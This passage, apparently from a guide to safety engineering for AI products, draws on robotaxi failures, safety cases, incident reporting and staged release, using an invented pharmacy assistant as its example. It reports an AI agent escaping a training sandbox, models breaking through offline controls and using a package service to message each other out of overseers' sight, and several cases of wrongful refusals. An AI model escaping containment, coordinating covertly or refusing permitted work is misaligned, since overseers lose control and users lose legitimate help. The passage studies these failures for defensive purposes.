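| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
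| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car, which is already moving |
| 5.8 | The software registers wheel slip and enters a degraded mode |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. It might have continued for 100 feet if the wheel slip had not triggered the degraded mode.

Cruise's cars could respond to a crash by pulling out of traffic or staying put. The software chose between these responses based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software misclassified this crash as a side impact and therefore pulled the car over. According to Cruise's summary of an outside investigation, a mapping error contributed, because the software did not detect that the car was already in the outermost lane. The investigators found no hardware or software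 failure, so this was a functional insufficiency.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed it so that a car would stay still after a crash like this one, because, according to NHTSA's recall notice, further movement can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. Koopman would go further and forbid any movement until the car has located every vulnerable person, including anyone underneath it. He also thinks the car should have waited briefly for its remote staff, who needed up to five seconds to connect. It waited a twentieth of a second. He suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly.

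The design also had a common cause of failure, because the same software that misidentified the crash also selected the response to it. A system's diagnosis is least reliable when it has just hit something it cannot identify, so the default should be the response that does the least harm if the diagnosis is wrong. Staying put for five seconds on a city street at night would have done very little harm.

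Test driving would probably not have exposed the flaw, which Cruise estimated could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once in 10 million to 100 million miles. Engineers doing a hazard analysis could have found it with less effort by asking when the command to pull over would be unsafe.

### The Waymo cars that stood still

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but sometimes a car asked remote staff to confirm that it could go and waited for the answer.

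Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that requests began to far exceed their usual volume at about 5 pm. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96 per cent of all the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car.

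*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. One stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The city concedes that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

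Requesting help in uncertain situations was reasonable for each car, but the plan failed because hundreds of cars did so at once. Suppose, for illustration, that 800 cars each request help after every ten minutes of driving and that the remote staff can answer 60 requests a minute. The cars make 80 requests a minute at first, so a queue forms. It stops growing when 200 cars are waiting, because the 600 still moving make only 60 requests a minute. A team that can handle three-quarters of the initial demand therefore leaves a quarter of the fleet stopped in the road at any time, with each car waiting more than three minutes for an answer.

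Waymo drew much the same lesson. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and said it was now adapting them to its current scale. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now sets off an internal alert, and staff can mark a region as blacked out so that cars send fewer requests. According to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, Waymo said at a March 2026 city hearing that it had also created a system for handling the most urgent problems first, but it would not disclose how many remote operators it had per car.

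In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith objects that the definition of a minimal risk condition sets no lower limit on how safe the stop must be. If a car pauses in a live lane to wait for help where a human driver would not, he says, it arguably should not count as Level 4, the level at which a car needs no human fallback. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may need to free particular cars first.

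Cars got stuck again in 2026, for other reasons. Heavy traffic after the 4 July fireworks stranded dozens of Waymos, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service in the city in November when cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams. A remedy for dark traffic lights was too narrow for either event, and planning for any cause that stops many cars at once would cover more cases.

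### Safe states for AI products

A chatbot can't pull over, but its developer has a wider choice of safe states than a car maker. The pharmacy examples are invented.

| Response | Closest car design | Pharmacy assistant | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse or abstain | Fail-safe | Gives no dose | The patient guesses |
| Answer only the safe part | Reduced operation | Explains how to store the tablets but gives no dose | The patient does not notice the gap |
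| Use a weaker model or simpler program | Reduced operation | Quotes the official leaflet | The leaflet does not fit the patient |
| Read-only mode | Reduced operation | Shows prescriptions but changes none | The record on display is out of date |
| Undo the action | None | Cancels a refill before the patient collects it | The patient already has it |
| Hand over to a person | Driver takes over | Passes the request to a pharmacist | Too many requests arrive together |
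| Halt the job | Minimal risk condition | Stops all refill processing | A change is left half finished |

Anthropic has used a weaker model as a fallback on a large scale. In June 2026, it released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that pass queries on topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, its next most capable model at the time. Customers can set Fable 5 to refuse such requests instead, and users get a message when the weaker model answers, according to *Behold Mythos!*.

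This fallback is safe against the hazard Anthropic was worried about, misuse of a very capable model, because a less capable model is less useful for that. In the pharmacy, the hazard is instead a wrong answer, and a weaker language model would probably give more of them. It might also share the main model's errors. A search of approved leaflets would be a better fallback because it can't invent a dose.

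Users also need to know when a product is working at a reduced level. At first, Anthropic limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models without telling users, as a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* shows. Silicon Canals reports that after criticism, the company agreed to make this restriction visible with a chat notice when Opus 4.8 takes over. A driver whose engine has silently lost half its power may pull out to overtake and find that the car will not accelerate. Likewise, a patient who gets general leaflet text should know that nobody has checked it against their prescription.

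### What refusals cost

Anthropic says it tuned the safeguards conservatively, that they sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they trigger in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average. An Anthropic representative told Fortune that the company was working to improve the safeguards (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026).

The 5 per cent figure includes both justified and unjustified interventions, so it is not a rate of wrongful refusals. If dangerous requests are rare, most of the interventions could be mistakes, as with the pharmacy's emergency alarms.

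An average can also hide how badly some users are affected. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 55.56 per cent when refusals counted as failures. It must have refused more than a third of the questions. These are exam questions, so most of the refusals were probably wrongful. A biologist would have found the product far less useful than the overall trigger rate suggests.

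Handing over to the weaker model seems to lose less performance than refusing. On a test of long tasks for AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it handled alone. The pass rate was 17.6 per cent on tasks where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8, whereas refusing would have scored zero on them. The combined rate was 22.0 per cent, which implies that the safeguards intervened in about 15 per cent of tasks. The diverted tasks may have been easier or harder than the others, so the difference of about five points is only a rough measure of the performance lost.

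At the pharmacy, the harm from a refusal depends on what the patient does next. Suppose a check withholds 200 of 10,000 dose answers, including 10 of the 14 wrong ones. It withholds 19 right answers for each wrong one. That may be acceptable if a pharmacist replies within minutes, since reviewing all 200 at three minutes each takes ten hours of work. If nobody replies, some of the 190 patients whose answers were right will skip a dose or guess, and the refusals could do more harm than the wrong answers would have.

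### Answers and actions have different time budgets

A wrong answer does harm when someone acts on it. A patient who reads one morning that the dose is "10 milligrams a day" instead of "10 milligrams a week" may not take the extra tablet until the next day. If a pharmacist finds the error within an hour, a phone call can still prevent the overdose. There is much less time to correct false reassurance given to a patient who is already ill, because it delays treatment as soon as the patient believes it.

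Some actions leave no time for a monitor to respond. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file, the harm is immediate. The calendar agent's email disclosed a medical appointment as soon as a colleague opened it. Detection afterward can't prevent such harm, so software or a person has to check every irreversible action beforehand.

Developers can often make an action reversible instead. *Planning for Mistakes* suggests measures such as keeping a document's history, but notes that some harm, such as a death in a train collision, cannot be undone. Software can mark a record as deleted and erase it a month later, or hold an email for a minute before sending it. The pharmacy could wait two hours between accepting a refill and preparing it.

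The delay has to be longer than the time needed to notice the error. If pharmacists review a sample of refills only in the evening, a two-hour delay is too short to stop an error made in the morning. The developer also needs a log of what each action relied on. Without one, staff who discover a fault would have to investigate every refill or none. Suppose the link to the prescription record starts supplying old data at 2 am and somebody notices at 9 am. Staff can use the log to list every refill made in those seven hours, cancel the ones nobody has collected and phone the other patients.

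### Halting a job

Companies that run AI agents also need a way to stop them. In September 2026, Stan reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an agent had reached the internet from a closed training environment and run for two and a half hours. In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a central system that tracks the company's research jobs and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

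The 35 seconds cover only the reaction. The time budget also has to include how long a monitor takes to raise an alert and how long someone takes to decide. In 35 seconds alone, an agent that uses a tool every five seconds could act seven more times. A fast halt therefore protects well against harm that builds up, such as an agent copying data for hours, but poorly against a single deletion.

The system also stops model output if Control Room goes down. This fail-safe design suits research, where an unnecessary halt mostly wastes time and computing power. It would also suit the pharmacy's refill changes, but not its emergency advice, which patients need most when other things have failed.

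A halt can also be temporary. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that behaved in unwanted ways during internal use. The company paused access, added a monitor that follows the whole series of actions, and restored limited access. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. When OpenAI replayed cases where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. But it replayed only a small set of cases, and the user who decides whether to continue may be in a hurry to finish.

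Halting halfway through a task can create a new hazard. To change a dose, the refill assistant might cancel the old prescription order and then create a new one. If it halts between the two steps, the patient has no order. The developer should group such steps so that the software completes both or neither.

### The refill assistant by day and at night

In the pharmacy's simplest safe state, the assistant makes no refill changes and a pharmacist takes over. Waymo's experience suggests testing that plan against a fault that affects every request, such as the loss of the live prescription record. (The figures are again illustrative.)

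The assistant normally handles 2,000 refills a day, and pharmacists review 60 of them, which takes three hours. If the record fails, all 2,000 go to the pharmacists, who would need 100 hours to review them. The assistant should therefore ask each patient how many days of tablets they have left. If 5 per cent of patients will run out before the next day, pharmacists can deal with those 100 requests in five hours, phoning the doctor's surgery if necessary, while the other 1,900 wait until the record is working again.

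No pharmacist is on duty at night, so the system can't hand requests over to one as it does during the day. Approving refills automatically would be unsafe and gain little, since most patients can't collect anything until the branch opens. Refusing every request is fine for someone who needs more cholesterol tablets next week but dangerous for someone who has run out of insulin.

If 200 requests arrive each night and 1 patient in 100 needs a dose before morning, two requests a night are urgent. The emergency ladder also relies on pharmacists to make about 190 calls a month to patients who don't answer questions about symptoms. If a quarter of those calls fall at night, that adds fewer than two a night. One pharmacist on call from home could handle all of this, so the chain can use a fail-operational design for the few urgent cases and a fail-safe one for the rest.

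| Situation | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refill | Read-only mode; the request waits for the record or a pharmacist | The assistant saves the request and states clearly that it has not ordered anything |
| Patient about to run out | Goes to the front of the pharmacists' queue | Goes to the pharmacist on call |
| Question about a dose | A pharmacist answers | The leaflet text, marked as general; urgent questions go to the pharmacist on call |
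| Possible emergency | Advice to call emergency services, with an alert to a pharmacist | The same advice, with an alert to the pharmacist on call |
| Nobody responds | Another branch takes the request | The app shows the number of an out-of-hours medical service |

The last row should not depend on anything that may already have failed. IEEE Spectrum describes a driver trapped among 20 Cruise cars that had lost their connection to the company's remote centre. The pharmacy's app should keep the emergency advice and telephone numbers on the patient's phone, so they appear even when the assistant is unreachable. If the chain can't provide a pharmacist on call, it should switch off the chat at night and show those numbers instead, because a patient who knows nobody is there is less likely to wait for a reply.

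The design also needs a plan for leaving the safe state. When the record is available again, the software should recheck each waiting refill, because a doctor may have changed the prescription in the meantime. It should release the first 50 and have a pharmacist review them before it processes the other 1,850.

The staff also have to practise. San Francisco wants robotaxi companies to test their emergency plans in joint exercises with the city, and to update those plans as their fleets grow. Cruise had a written crash response plan, but according to Koopman its staff did not follow it in October 2023 because it was "too manually intensive". The pharmacy could disconnect the prescription record on a quiet morning and measure how long patients who have run out of tablets wait for a pharmacist. It should repeat the exercise at night, with the on-call pharmacist's phone switched off.

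## Make the case for release and keep checking afterwards

By the time the pharmacy assistant is ready for patients, its developer has a hazard analysis, test results, several checks and a plan for failures. Somebody still has to decide whether this is enough. Makers of driverless cars support that decision with a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe enough for a stated use.

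### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case begins with a broad claim, which engineers break into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. One branch of the pharmacy's case might be:

- Claim: among adult patients of this chain, the assistant misses fewer than 1 emergency in 1,000.
- Evidence: it handled 3,000 test emergencies without a miss.
- Argument: the test messages resemble what patients really write, the tested version is the one going into use, and 3,000 successes are enough for 95 per cent confidence.

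The argument is the easiest part to leave out. A developer who files only the test report doesn't have to state the assumption that the test messages resemble real ones, so nobody gets a chance to challenge it.

UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles and other autonomous products, first appeared in 2020 and requires a safety case. Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise crash, did much of the drafting. The standard lists topics that the case must address, such as machine learning, maintenance and the people around the vehicle, but sets no pass mark and prescribes no technology. An assessor independent of the developers then examines the case. The company must also choose measurements that would reveal, once the vehicle is in use, that a claim in the case was wrong. The pharmacy could use the share of reviewed conversations that contain a missed emergency.

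### A complete example: SMIRK

Few complete safety cases for trained models are public. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published one in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, together with the software it covers. SMIRK is a demonstration system that brakes for pedestrians and runs only in a simulator. A neural network detects pedestrians in camera images, and a separate check flags images too unlike the training data.

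The team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York with six stages:

1. Decide what the safety case for the model has to cover.
2. Turn the safety requirements for the whole system into requirements for the model.
3. Work out what data those requirements call for, and collect it.
4. Train the model.
5. Test it on data that had no influence on the training.
6. Put it into the complete system and test that.

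The last stage is necessary because a detector can do well on a set of images and still recognise a pedestrian too late for the car to stop. SMIRK's tests therefore included braking in the simulator.

Borg and colleagues kept the operational design domain minimal, but AMLAS still required 34 pieces of evidence, and the safety case was large. A company that plans to add operating conditions later should expect its safety case to grow.

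They also describe three difficulties. The first is that a simulator is a poor source of negative examples, the images that contain no pedestrian. A simulated street contains only the objects somebody has modelled, so it lacks many of the oddly shaped bins, shadows and posters on real streets that a detector might mistake for a person. A low false alarm rate in the simulator is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low on real streets.

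Detection scores were also harder to interpret than the team expected. The detector draws a box around each pedestrian, and testers usually score it by dividing the area it shares with the correct box by the total area the two boxes cover. If the detector's box is the right size but a third of its width too far to one side, the score is 0.5. That is a detection under one common threshold and a miss under a stricter one, though the car might brake in time either way.

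Finally, the team had to choose between trained models with a formula that combined several kinds of error. Suppose that in the same test model A misses 2 pedestrians and raises 12 false detections, while model B misses 4 and raises 3. If all errors count equally, B has the lower error score, 7 to 14, but if a miss counts ten times as much as a false detection, A has the lower score, 32 to 43. The formula determines how many needless stops count as much as one missed pedestrian, so Borg and colleagues want the whole team to agree on it.

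"Ergo, SMIRK is Safe" claims that its evidence is sufficient for the model in SMIRK. The claim applies to a simulated car and excludes deliberate attacks. A car maker could reuse the argument's structure but would need new evidence for real roads.

### A case that its authors could not complete

Unlike SMIRK's developers, a company that buys a language model doesn't control the training data. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects a safety case. It uses Talk2Drive, an open-source research system in which a driver speaks a command, software transcribes it, and a language model chooses a script that controls the car.

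They start from the claim that the feature is safe within a defined domain, then focus on one hazard, delayed steering. The two causes they consider are that the model responds too slowly or that it fails to do what the driver wants. They treat the second as a problem of value alignment under ISO/PAS 8800, and base their argument about it on how the company selects the model, tests it and adds guardrails.

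The study tested four models with 30 spoken commands, ten each for a motorway, a junction and a car park. The distances in the table are based on a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour.

| Model | Average response | Longest response | Distance covered in the longest | Same script as a simple keyword rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 128 m | 17 of 30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 126 m | 21 of 30 |
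| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 145 m | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (language model alone) | 105 s | 2.9 km | 19 of 30 |

The last column does not measure correctness. For "Please speed up", the keyword rule chose a lane change to the left, and all four models agreed with it. Individual failures are more informative. When the driver said "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo replied that it could not assist. When the driver asked to slow down and move right, the transcription was empty, and Claude Opus 4.5 still chose a lane change to the left.

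Feakins and colleagues conclude that slow responses, refusals and transcription errors are decisive barriers to using language models this way in safety-critical driving. Their safety argument remains incomplete because the tests did not support its claims about speed or alignment, and the team could not say how a monitor for the model would work.

The experiment was small, and someone spoke the commands again for each model, so some of the differences between models came from the transcription. The paper's conclusion that reasoning models are entirely unsuitable for cars is too broad, since it rests on two models, one of which was too slow to finish the test. But a single refusal to stop proves that the hazard exists.

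Like the car maker, the pharmacy's developer can't inspect the training data, so its case for release has to rely more on its choice of model, its own tests and the checks around the model.

### OpenAI's safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had made safety cases part of the company's process.

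According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Each review covers the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

The stages work like different operational design domains. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it does not yet trust alignment training to prevent harm. Once staff use the model in their work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. Evidence that the isolation worked is then of little use, so the case has to rest on how the model behaves.

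OpenAI tightened these rules after an incident in July. During a cybersecurity test, its models got around the controls that were supposed to keep them offline and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had found an internal service for distributing software packages, which they used both to reach the internet and as a message board between agents that should have been isolated from one another. A safety case that listed "agents cannot communicate" and "agents cannot get online" as separate protections would not have covered this common-cause failure.

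### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports with a similar structure. The August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, into eight main claims, several with numbered sub-claims. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide. Another is that they are very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all situations without anyone having detected it.

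Four sub-claims support that second claim, covering experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and tests of their alignment. Anthropic judges that each sub-claim alone supports a conclusion of only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. A model that recognises tests and behaves well in them could undermine at least two of them, the experience with earlier models and the current tests. Anthropic lists this awareness of tests among the report's limitations.

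METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report far from adequate to confidently rule out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

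Their verdict therefore soon goes out of date. A car that is safe because its motor is weak needs a new safety case when it gets a stronger motor, and AI developers release stronger models every few months.

A second review had a similar result. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

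### The objection that safety cases are one-sided

A company that writes a safety case usually wants to sell the product. Leveson has long objected that people who set out to prove a system safe tend to find evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. For example, in 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that a type with a thirty-year record must be safe.

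Defenders of safety cases reply that a test report or checklist can be one-sided too, and that a written argument gives critics something to attack. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases" so that authors would look for danger. Feakins and colleagues also show that an honest author can finish with some claims still unsupported. The pharmacy could assign one pharmacist to argue against release, provide time and access to the data, and publish that argument beside the main one.

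An outside reviewer is a stronger protection if the reviewer is independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR's criticisms of Anthropic suggest that it can still reach unwelcome conclusions, but a reviewer without legal powers depends on the company's consent. OpenAI has supported two California bills, one on independent safety assessments and one on standards for AI auditors.

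These reviews suggest what an outside reviewer should ask for:

- The exact versions and uses that the case covers, including use by staff and contractors.
- Original test results and examples of failures. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, but examples missing from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.
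- Permission to run tests. When reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) also drew on its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete.
- Proof that each safeguard was switched on throughout the period.
- The result that would have made the company decide against release, written down before the tests.
- The right to publish the verdict and to say what the company removed. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, though it made no redactions.

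Outside assessors who get more access may also be able to publish less of their evidence. Anthropic supplied extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Readers therefore can't check much of the reasoning behind the conclusion.

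Reviewers can help improve a case as well as judge it. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review in which it anticipated changes to the report.

### Reporting incidents in cars and AI

A safety case is a prediction, and the company has to keep checking it after release. American car makers regularly send NHTSA figures on deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims. In 2021 NHTSA also ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. If complaints form a pattern, NHTSA investigators open a preliminary evaluation, which can lead to an engineering analysis and a request for a recall. A manufacturer that decides a car has a safety defect must tell NHTSA within five working days, then notify owners and repair the car for free.

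AI developers now have reporting duties too, but for a narrower set of events. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI has written a single governance framework to meet both laws.

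California's reporting deadline starts earlier than the one for car recalls. BMW took fifteen weeks to get from the first sign of its steering fault to a recall decision, and its five days to report began only after that decision. Under SB 53, a developer's deadline runs from the date it discovers a critical incident, although it may still dispute whether an event was one.

The kinds of harm covered differ more. NHTSA can act on a defect that has hurt nobody, as in the BMW recall, while the AI rules are meant for disasters. OpenAI's framework, as described in Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, defines systemic risk as a foreseeable single incident with more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. A pharmacy assistant that gave wrong doses to one patient at a time would probably never fall under these rules, so its developer should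 keep its own incident log, tell the model's supplier about errors, and report injuries under whatever rules apply to pharmacies.

OpenAI's internal policy goes beyond what the law requires. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company investigates every failed safeguard, whether or not anyone was harmed, and that any employee can propose an incident for publication. If staff disagree about whether to publish it, an internal safety group decides.

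Companies also have to check that their safeguards are still running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone make biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Tests of the filters themselves could not have revealed this.

A car briefly lights its warning lamps at every start so the driver can see that they work. The pharmacy could likewise send a fake emergency through each route into the product every morning, including the app, the website and the staff version, and confirm that an alarm reaches a pharmacist. It would then discover a missing check within a day.

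According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the agent that got online in September, even though its monitor detected the access within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later. A better monitor would have removed little of that delay, so the pharmacy should record the time of each step in its response to a problem.

### A model update as a new part

Retraining can create new errors while fixing old ones, so a new version of a model is more like a sensor of a different design than an identical replacement. The safety evidence for the old version no longer covers it.

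Suppose the pharmacy tests both versions on the same 5,000 refill requests. The new version corrects 12 of the old one's errors and makes 8 new ones. It makes fewer errors overall, but the developer should read each of the 8 new ones before release, because staff and patients have learned to trust the assistant in those situations.

How much to repeat depends on what has changed:

| Change to the pharmacy assistant (invented) | What to repeat |
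|---|---|
| New version of the model | All tests, including the joint test of the assistant and its checks, and the setting of alarm thresholds |
| New instructions for the same model | All tests, because the instructions can affect every answer |
| New tool or source of data | The hazard analysis for the new commands, then all tests |
| Updated drug database | Tests of every drug that changed, and a sample of the others |
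| New wording for a warning | The trial with volunteers |

Blockport reports that OpenAI's framework likewise requires revised model reports when further training or a new integration changes a model's abilities or risks.

Test cases also become less informative once a developer has used them to fix failures. AMLAS keeps test data separate from training data, but that separation is easy to lose. If the assistant misses five emergencies and the developer rewrites its instructions until it recognises those five, the next version will pass them without necessarily being better at recognising others. The developer should keep old failures as a permanent set that every version must pass, and measure the miss rate on new cases.

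### Releasing in steps

The safest first step is to run the new version on real conversations without showing patients its answers. Over a month, both versions would process all 200,000 conversations, including about 100 emergencies. If the versions disagreed on 0.5 per cent, pharmacists would need 50 hours to read those 1,000 conversations at three minutes each. The pharmacists would find most cases where only one version was wrong, but not emergencies that both versions missed, so they should also read a random sample of the rest.

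Next, the developer could give the new version to 1 per cent of patients for a week. That covers about 460 conversations and probably no emergencies, so it can expose common faults, such as answers that patients find confusing, but provides almost no evidence about missed emergencies. It also limits the harm. If the new version unexpectedly missed 1 emergency in 10, a full release would miss about two in the first week, compared with an expected 0.02 at 1 per cent.

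The developer can then move to 10 per cent and finally to everyone.

### When to withdraw a version

Before release, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the new version, the developer should write down the conditions for withdrawing it. For some events, the developer should switch off a function at once. A single refill that goes through without the check against the prescription record is enough, because it shows that a safeguard has failed. The same applies if the supplier changes the model without notice, because the safety case then no longer describes the product in use.

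The response to missed emergencies should follow a numerical rule. A version at the limit of 1 in 1,000 would miss at least one emergency in about 10 per cent of months, so a single miss does not prove that the version is worse than allowed, but it should still start an investigation the same day. A version at the limit would miss two in a month only about once in 18 years, which is rare enough to justify going back to the old version immediately.

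That rule is slow to catch a moderately bad version. A version that missed 1 emergency in 100, ten times the limit, would have only a 26 per cent chance of two misses in any month, even if pharmacists found every miss. The developer should therefore also act on warning signs that occur more often than misses, such as a rise in emergencies that the assistant recognises only after a second message.

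The pharmacy can go back to the old version only if it still exists. A supplier may retire a model soon after replacing it, and the old instructions and alarm thresholds may not suit another model. The pharmacy should get a written commitment on how long each version will remain available, store each version's settings with it, and practise switching back. If the old version is gone, the pharmacy can only fall back to the safe state, with refill changes off and pharmacists handling the urgent requests.
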